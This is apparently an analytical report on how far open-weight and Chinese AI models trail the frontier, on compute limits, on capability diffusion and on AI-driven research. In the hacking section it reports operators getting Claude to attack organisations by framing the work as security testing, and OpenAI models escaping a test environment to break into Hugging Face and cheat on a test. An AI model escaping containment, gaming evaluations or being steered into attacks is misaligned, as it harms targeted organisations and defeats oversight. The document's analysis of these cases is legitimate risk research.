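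The analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders had what the follower has now, which was 4.3 months for R1 at its release. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to match the leaders' current best, which nobody can know until the follower does so. In September 2024, a government worried about o1-preview could only have guessed how long followers would take to match it. Helen Toner's adaptation buffer is a forward-looking gap, but nearly all published figures are backward-looking, so they are a good guide to the buffer only if followers keep up their pace.

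Dating each gap by the leader's release can also create a false trend toward shorter lags. If a closed model came out three months ago, only followers that caught up within three months can be counted so far, so recent lags always look short. Dating each gap by the follower's release avoids this problem.

A short lag also does not mean that a follower is close to the best model. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several hard tests. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

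Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines many tests into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and counted the time since a clearly better closed model had first appeared. The average lag was four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would have raised the average to six months.

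The estimated lag for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, depends on the rule used. It scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Comparing the scores alone puts Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind, but the looser rule allows for uncertainty and could count it as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even newer models.

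The average difference in score was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leaders need nearly seven months to gain 8 points, which is closer to the six-month figure than to the four-month one.

### What the measurements found

Several others have measured the gap. Ihle (2026) applied the method of marks to 17 tests, including eight private ones, whose questions the testers try to keep secret. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared the hacking skills of open-weight and frontier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also includes a study of hacking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis divided the years since 2022 into eras and timed how long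 open models took to match the closed model that began each one.

*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article, reports Mozilla's analysis of data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete half the time. The article notes that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, advocates for open models.

| Source | Period or date | Comparison | Method | Lag |
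|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open behind closed | Distance between the two groups' curves on a general index | 3.5 months (range 1.1–5.3) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open behind closed | Daily comparison on the same index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese behind American | General index | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
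| Ihle | May 2026 | Open behind closed | Score marks on 17 tests | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open behind closed | Hacking exercises and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Open behind the first closed model of an era | Average of the era's leading tests | 8.5 months for reasoning, 4.8 and 6 for agents |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open behind closed | Curves fitted to METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |
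| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open behind closed | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |

The rise from 3.5 to 4 months in Epoch AI's general figures is not good evidence that followers slowed down, because Epoch changed its method between the two studies and the later figure is well within the earlier range.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates disagree partly because some measure the lag of open-weight models and others the lag of Chinese models. Until DeepSeek's rise, the best open-weight models were often American. Epoch AI rated Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model level with the best closed model for a few weeks in the summer of 2024, which shortened the average lag of open models but not of Chinese ones.

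The choice of test matters more, because a developer can train on a public test's questions, or on very similar exercises, and raise its score without improving much at anything else. Ihle found that the lag was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. He also found that the lag on both kinds was shortest around January 2025, when R1 appeared, and has grown since. Epoch AI tested whether models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, an unusual subject for a developer to train on, and found a lag of about seven months.

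Estimates of how long open models took to match o1-preview vary just as much. The lag was 4.3 months on the tests where R1 passed the same marks. On the reasoning tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 fell short, and an updated version closed the gap only after 8.5 months. On WeirdML, a private test made up of unusual machine-learning problems, open models still had not caught up after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

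Even private tests may make open models look better than they are. Nathan Lambert writes in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of Anthropic's better software around the model.

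Leaders also hold models back before release, and a lag measured from release dates misses that time. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They also consider the case where Anthropic finished training Mythos, Fable's close relative, in mid-February 2026. Fable came out 114 days later, and Kimi K3 about five weeks after that. Measured from the end of Mythos's training to K3's release, the lag would be about five months rather than five weeks. That overcorrects, because Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before launching it.

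Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a host's faulty installation can lower a model's score. AISI used outside hosts and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, mainly because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a given score early by luck.

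When Artificial Analysis replaces some of the tests in its index, every model's score changes, so readers can't directly compare a gap on the old version with one on the new.

Six to nine months seems a better estimate than four for the lag in general ability in the first half of 2026. It fits Epoch AI's stricter rule, the 8-point difference in scores and most of the results on private tests. The lag is longer for people with little hardware. Mozilla found that the best open model trailed the leader by 3 points on Artificial Analysis's index, but the best one that fits on a single server trailed by 10, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip trailed by 23.

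### Hacking skills

The lag in hacking ability is the most directly useful to measure, because it shows how long defenders have to fix their systems. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking exercises. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, released the previous November. It was about four months behind in individual skills and nearly seven months behind in carrying out a whole attack. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill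 or because it loses track of a long plan.

The gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. But AISI's researchers warned that this does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps they had seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

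Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of how well a model finds known security flaws. It beat the leading models Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It came behind both on a test of developing exploits. In October, Epoch AI combined several hacking tests and placed GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models.

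A model that far behind can still do harm. Later that month Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

### Is the lag shrinking?

In mid-2026, many people thought the followers would soon catch up. An executive interviewed about AISI's findings in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* said that "soon there won't be a gap at all". Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a blog post from an AI company, drew a straight line through past lags on Artificial Analysis's index, which reached zero around 3 December 2026. Around that date, the best open model was 18 points behind the best closed one.

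Cloutier and colleagues, who make a more careful case, say that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. In their tests, open models first matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI began selling it to developers in March 2023. Open models then took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2.

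The pattern rests on three eras, and the result for the latest one depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. If the lag is six months, it is more than half of the earlier 8.5. Leaders also release models much more often now. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that a new one came out every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. At those rates, leaders would release about two models in the time followers took to match o1-preview, and about three in the time they took to match Opus 4.5. Releases don't all represent the same amount of progress, but by this measure followers are not catching up faster.

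### November 2026

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap between Chinese and Western models, then three to six months, might grow to as much as nine months if obstacles to distillation continued to slow Chinese developers. Nobody had yet measured a lag that long.

The reports came mostly from unnamed people close to the companies. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. One source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The source added that new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which depends heavily on chips rented overseas, expected the time between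 its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to all of them.

A developer that releases models less often is further behind on average, even if each new model is equally close to the frontier when it comes out. Suppose a developer's models are always four months behind on release. If the next one arrives six months later, the lag grows from four months to ten in that time and averages seven. If the next one takes a year, the lag averages ten months. The increase would be smaller for followers as a group, because other developers release models in between.

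The gap also widened on Artificial Analysis's index. In early September the best open model was three points behind the best closed one. By late November Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, and the leaders had released new models, so the size of the change is weak evidence of how much Chinese developers slowed down.

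### Chips, borrowing or know-how

That autumn, Chinese researchers lost some of their access to American models' outputs and faced losing some of their chips, but they were no less skilled than before. If this caused the delays, then the lag is due much more to limited compute and reliance on American models' outputs than to missing know-how, at least for these companies.

The earlier rough calculation for China, which put the delay from missing compute at about 13 months, also suggests that the lag is sensitive to both compute and borrowing. The United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. That gap is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If missing know-how adds no delay, losing about 40% of either China's compute or its benefit from borrowing would raise its lag from six and a half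 months to nine.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation and compute to take effect at different times. Limits on distillation first affect post-training, and so the smaller updates between major releases, while limits on compute affect the large pretraining runs that flagship models need. If Anthropic's new defences work as well as it claims and borrowing closes half the gap, Chinese updates should fall noticeably further behind in 2027, even from developers with enough chips.

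But distillers may find substitutes. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models for training data. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry, though mostly to build small models (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

Leading Chinese developers probably have most of the know-how they need. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert's simplest explanation for that model's success is that Zhipu, which released its first GLM model in 2021, is very good at its work. Zhipu says that GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released in November, performs as well as models three or four times its size. Zilan Qian, a researcher writing for ChinaTalk, thinks a shortage of advanced chips and memory is what holds China back. She notes that of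 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier without a large flow of returning staff, although a few people, such as Moonshot's chief executive, may have brought back a lot of know-how.

But borrowing a stronger model's outputs can hide a lack of know-how, because it saves a follower some of the skilled work of designing exercises and grading answers, as well as money and chips. If Zhipu slowed down when it lost those outputs, part of the delay may be the time its staff need to learn to do that work well. The companies' sources would have little reason to mention this, since American restrictions are a more flattering excuse for a late product.

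A shortage of funding could also explain a longer lag. In mid-2026 Lambert expected Chinese open-model developers to have trouble raising money as soon as late that year, and expected their models to show the effects three to nine months later. That would be in 2027, when any effects of the chip and distillation limits should also appear.

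## Great powers, firms and small groups

Most of the measured lags are those of a few well-funded companies. People who predict that "many actors" will soon have a frontier capability usually mean a much larger population. They may be claiming that a rival great power will catch up, that many more companies will compete with the leaders, or that small groups, including criminals and terrorists, will get the capability too.

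The evidence for each claim depends on whether the ability in question is running a good model, adapting one or training one at the frontier. The table gives rough counts of actors with each ability in late 2026. Near-frontier here means no more than about a year behind the best closed model. Nobody takes a census of private use, so the counts for running and adapting models are order-of-magnitude guesses.

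| Actor | Run a near-frontier model | Adapt one | Train one at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers (United States, China) | Both, though the United States has the chips to run far more copies | Both | One. American developers have made every frontier model since 2023 |
| Firms | Tens of thousands or more. Chips that can hold the largest open model rent for about $42 an hour | Thousands. Airbnb and Cursor are examples | Perhaps three to six within six months of the leader, and about nine within twelve |
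| Small groups | Many thousands on rented chips. Far more can run older models on a gaming card | Thousands. People had uploaded over 100,000 versions of Qwen by early 2026 | None known |

### What limits China

China can run and adapt near-frontier models without foreign help, because its own companies make most of the good open ones. It can also train models about as good as American ones from roughly half a year earlier. But since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States. By this strict standard, only one country has frontier AI, fewer than the nine that have nuclear weapons.

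China's main shortage is compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. 80,000 Hours gives 16 to one, probably because the two figures count different things. China's 10% leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, so China has more compute to work with than that share suggests. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

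Chinese factories can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The rest rely on stockpiles, smuggling or a slower substitute. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. These are estimates, but Huawei's 2026 total agrees with the shipments it expects, as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

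The yield problem described earlier probably led Huawei to use smaller dies in its newest chip. The 2025 chip had two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. The 2026 chip depends much more on SMIC, and its two dies are only about 400 square millimetres each. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, that change would raise the share of working dies from under 4% to about 14%. SMIC's real defect rate is secret, but Epoch AI also thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies.

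Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000 H100 equivalents, 7% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The largest site in August 2024 had about the same capacity as Huawei's, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. Chinese companies can combine several sites or rent computing capacity abroad, so this two-year gap overstates how far behind their training runs are.

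China does not appear to be short of AI talent. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number of them stay to work there. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Low revenue makes it harder for a developer to pay for chips, even when it is allowed to buy or rent them.

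### Counting the firms

At the end of 2025, roughly four developers were within six months of the frontier and seven were within a year, counting the leader, based on Epoch AI's index. A developer is within six months of the leader if its best model is at least as good as the leader's best was six months earlier. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so six months is about 7 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0 points, and OpenAI (152.0), Anthropic (149.9) and xAI (147.4) were within 7 points of it. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, each at about 145, were within 14. These counts could easily be off by one or two, because the scores are uncertain by several points and Epoch AI's table has no score for Zhipu's best model of that autumn.

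At the end of 2023, only OpenAI was within six months of the frontier. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, so by December, nine months later, no rival had matched it. Several companies were probably within twelve months, because they only had to match the much weaker ChatGPT of late 2022. The longest lead since GPT-4's, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

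The number of firms close to the frontier therefore grew quickly between 2023 and 2025. The trend in 2026 is less clear. Meta came back to just behind the leaders, and Zhipu's GLM models joined the best open ones, which would bring the number within a year of the leader to about nine. The number within six months depends on the test, because the Chinese developers are about six months behind. For example, on *DAYJOB*, a test of legal work from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, OpenAI's best model scored 41.4% and no other developer's exceeded 27%. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 22.0%, within five points of the best models from Anthropic and Google and ahead of Meta's.

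Rising costs may stop the number of frontier AI companies from growing much further. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that pays for serving customers rather than training, but a newcomer would need customers too. In September 2024, xAI took the record for the largest AI data centre with 100,000 H100 chips. Taking the record in late 2026 would require more than ten times as much computing power.

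Ownership of AI chips is also becoming more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller developers can rent from them, as Anthropic does, but the owners decide whom to supply, and two of the five also compete at the frontier.

Many more firms can train a respectable model than can train a leading one. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20 points to Inkling 2 Mini, a small open model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, when the leader had 65. Companies gain experience by training such models, so more of them could try to train a leading model if they found the money.

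### Hardware for a small group

Moonshot published most of the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, the largest open model, as four-bit numbers. These take up half a byte each, so the files total 1.56 terabytes. AMD (2026) ran the model on a single machine with eight of its MI355X chips. Such a machine is far too expensive for most individuals to buy, but they can rent one. Spheron lists chips with enough memory to hold the four-bit version at $41.76 an hour, which is about $1,000 a day or $30,000 a month.

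Most people would do better to pay to use a copy that someone else runs. Thunder Compute reports that K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens through Moonshot or a marketplace. At that rate, an hour's rent on a machine would buy about 2.8 million output tokens. A small group would rent its own machine mainly for privacy, or to run a version without safety training. A single job might take only a few hours, which would cost hundreds of dollars.

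Cheaper hardware may also work. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) explains that the model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. It therefore needs a lot of memory but much less computation. A post on the model's Hugging Face page, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes keeping most of the weights in an old server's ordinary memory and using a graphics card for part of the work. This would be slow, and the post does not show that it works well, but speed matters little to someone who can leave a job running overnight.

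A desktop computer can run only much smaller models. The best gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to comfortably run a model of about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that such models trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model that the Korean company LG released in July 2025 scored 74% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

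The lag may also have grown since. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match Zhipu's GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026, so on this forecast a frontier capability takes about 21 months to reach a desktop. Osman called his forecast conservative. Together with the 23-point gap that Mozilla measured for models that fit on a single chip, it suggests that desktop machines in late 2026 offered capabilities between one and two years old.

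Small teams can adapt models of this size too. Researchers from Stanford and other American institutions built s1, released in January 2025, by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a thousand worked examples of reasoning. It scored 59.6% on GPQA, compared with 47.0% for the original. The training took very little computing, but it relied on worked examples from a Google model and a starting model from Alibaba.

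### Why a novice still struggles in a laboratory

Whether an actor can do harm with a model also depends on its other resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares those resources to a ladder and the point at which a harmful act becomes feasible to a gate. A state already has most of its ladder, made up of staff, money, materials and equipment, while a novice has very little. The same model can add a few rungs to either ladder, which may be enough for the state to reach the gate but not the novice.

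The best test of how much a model helps a novice comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day in a Massachusetts laboratory on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to have internet access without AI and 77 to have internet access plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants had to choose their own materials from a long list that included irrelevant ones.

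The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and got further through nearly every intermediate step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

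The participants' experience suggests why the help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. The AI group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about DNA sequences and materials that a novice could not easily spot. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. This is roughly what Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge would predict, since a video can show what a healthy culture looks like better than a page of text can.

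One result counts against a strong version of that account. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it alone. People can learn some skills that look tacit through videos and repeated attempts.

The trial could also have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It tested ordinary novices with four hours of training in using AI, and models from mid-2025 that are now well behind current ones. But it also spared participants the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it probably overstates what they could do on their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped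 fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

Results from written tests are more alarming. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. The difference between that result and the laboratory trial's roughly indicates how much a plan leaves out. Experts can supply what is missing, so AI may help them more. In 2026, researchers used AI to generate genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, made nearly 300 of them and found that 16 worked. That project needed specialists, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work.

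Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, shows that money and degrees don't guarantee success. In the early 1990s it had several trained scientists, its own laboratories and far more money than most terrorist groups. It tried for years to make biological weapons and released what it had made several times, apparently without making anyone seriously ill. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was one used in animal vaccines. The cult then had more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin was impure and its release methods were crude, but the subway attack killed more than a dozen people.

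The cult's biological weapons effort failed for several reasons that are hard to separate: poor starting material, impatient leaders, and scientists working in secret and outside their specialities. An AI adviser might have caught some of the errors, but it could not have supplied the material or the years of practice. The sarin attacks show that a group that fails with one kind of weapon can switch to an easier one, so it is risky to rely too much on the skill barrier.

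### Why the barrier falls sooner in hacking

Hacking needs no materials or manual dexterity. A model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, so it can do the work itself rather than only describe it. CSIS adds that developers train models hardest on skills that a computer can easily check, such as programming.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The operators got Anthropic's Claude model to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in only at a few important decisions. The campaign succeeded against a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes reported false findings, so the operators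 still had to check its work. Anthropic published few technical details, which made its account hard for outsiders to verify.

The operators were probably professionals, so the campaign shows that AI can save skilled hackers a great deal of labour but is weaker evidence that it can replace their skill. The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 is more relevant to whether AI can replace skill. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, without guidance from a human hacker, to get answers that would help them cheat on the test. A novice with a similarly capable model might be able to carry out an attack by doing little more than choosing a target.

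Anthropic could close the accounts of the people behind the 2025 campaign, but no company can cut off someone running a downloaded model. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 was about as good at AISI's hacking exercises as Anthropic's best model from February, which was newer than the Claude that the spies had used. So within about nine months of the campaign, anyone who could rent the chips could probably run a model as good at hacking as the one the spies used. They would still have to build the software that directs the model, choose targets and avoid arrest.

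The argument that AI capability will inevitably spread is strongest for small groups using older capabilities and weakest for training at the frontier, where the cost of keeping up is still rising. More companies may come close to the frontier, and China may take the lead, but neither outcome follows from people being able to run last year's models at home.

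## What happens to unwritten skill when AI does AI research

Every company that has come near the frontier either started with experienced people or hired them. That experience may stop being necessary as AI systems take over parts of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and helping train other models.

One prediction is that the know-how barrier will fall for everyone. If a model has absorbed what a good research engineer knows, anyone who can run the model has that skill, and a newcomer no longer has to hire staff from OpenAI or DeepMind. The opposite prediction is that the leading companies will pull further ahead, because they can use their best models before anyone else can, including to build the next ones. Both could happen if followers learn faster than they used to but leaders advance even faster.

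### Can a model hold tacit knowledge?

The barrier can fall this way only if models can absorb skill that people have not written down. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that they can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. By his definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it represents the rule and drives its behaviour, even though nobody wrote the rule in. For example, a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might behave as if it looked at ears or at pupils, but it has tacit knowledge of the ear rule only if that rule actually produces its answers.

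Davies thought neural networks could not meet this standard. Budding thinks language models can, and cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also described walking past the Brandenburg Gate to reach the tower, so the edit had changed something that several answers depended on. She calls the evidence preliminary, and it concerns a fact that anyone could write down. Even if a model holds such a fact in a form that nobody can read, that doesn't mean it can learn things that never appear in its training data.

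Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, doubt that current models can learn collective tacit knowledge, the kind that belongs to a community. Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper attacking their type of detector. They recognised it as fringe science and ignored it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author and the argument resembled old attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgments mostly by talking in small groups, and that models have no access to those conversations. Models would be unable to learn research taste in AI for the same reason.

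They accept that relational knowledge, which people could describe if they took the trouble, eventually gets into print. Early builders of the TEA laser often failed because they put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made its connecting wire too long. People who had copied a working laser mounted the capacitor above the electrode, some without knowing why it helped. Scientists later explained the reason in terms of inductance, and a model trained on their explanation would learn it too. If models learn such skills only from written explanations, they will always be somewhat out of date. That is a problem for a laboratory trying to advance the frontier, but much less of one for a follower trying to match last year's model.

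The argument is weaker for AI than for physics. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as part of the conversation, and an AI laboratory has years of these, along with its code and experiment records. They concede that a model placed inside an expert group might pick up some of the group's understanding. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) goes further, claiming that models can infer experts' tacit knowledge from their decisions and turn it into steps novices can follow. But a model needs records of those decisions, and the leading companies own the records of frontier training. If models can learn taste this way, the leaders' internal models will probably learn it first.

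### Good engineers, poor researchers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the best outside test of what research agents can do. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and money to rent chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

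The agents did all the engineering, except that people had to fix one bug in the software that ran them. They searched the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't solve. Meta's staff had to do the same sort of troubleshooting for OPT-175B, though on a far larger scale.

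The research was poor, and both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like the experts' own but dropped them after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and found many of the flaws that the experts later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the paper had most of the same faults, but this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

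Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders also disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The papers were bad enough that these limitations probably didn't change the verdict, but a newer model might do better. Anthropic's own evidence is more favourable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite the company's comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models. Choosing a good next step may be easier than noticing that a whole project has failed.

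Judgment could improve quickly if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, because developers could then use the reviewers' verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers the AI reviewed deserved rejection and the reviewers might simply reject everything.

An agent that is only a good engineer is already useful to a follower, because it can carry out methods that have been written down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, describes a test that gives models the code and data behind a published paper and asks them to replicate its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later. Published methods should therefore spread faster than they did when DeepSeek released R1, but this does not speed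 the spread of methods that the leaders keep secret.

### How much faster the leaders are moving

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders cannot check the ratings. The figure measures Claude's share of the work, not the company's pace of progress, and Anthropic found no sustained doubling of that pace.

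These findings are compatible because research has slow steps that agents don't speed up. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster. The whole project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 55% as long as before, so it goes only 1.8 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this effect, called Amdahl's law, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

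Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution could make progress accelerate by itself, without more staff or chips. Better algorithms make a more capable model, the model adds to the research effort, and the research produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if

a × b × c > 1

Here a is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so a is about 1. The term c is the number of points a model gains on Epoch AI's capability index for every 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is about 6.5. The term b is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. Given these values of a and c, b has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

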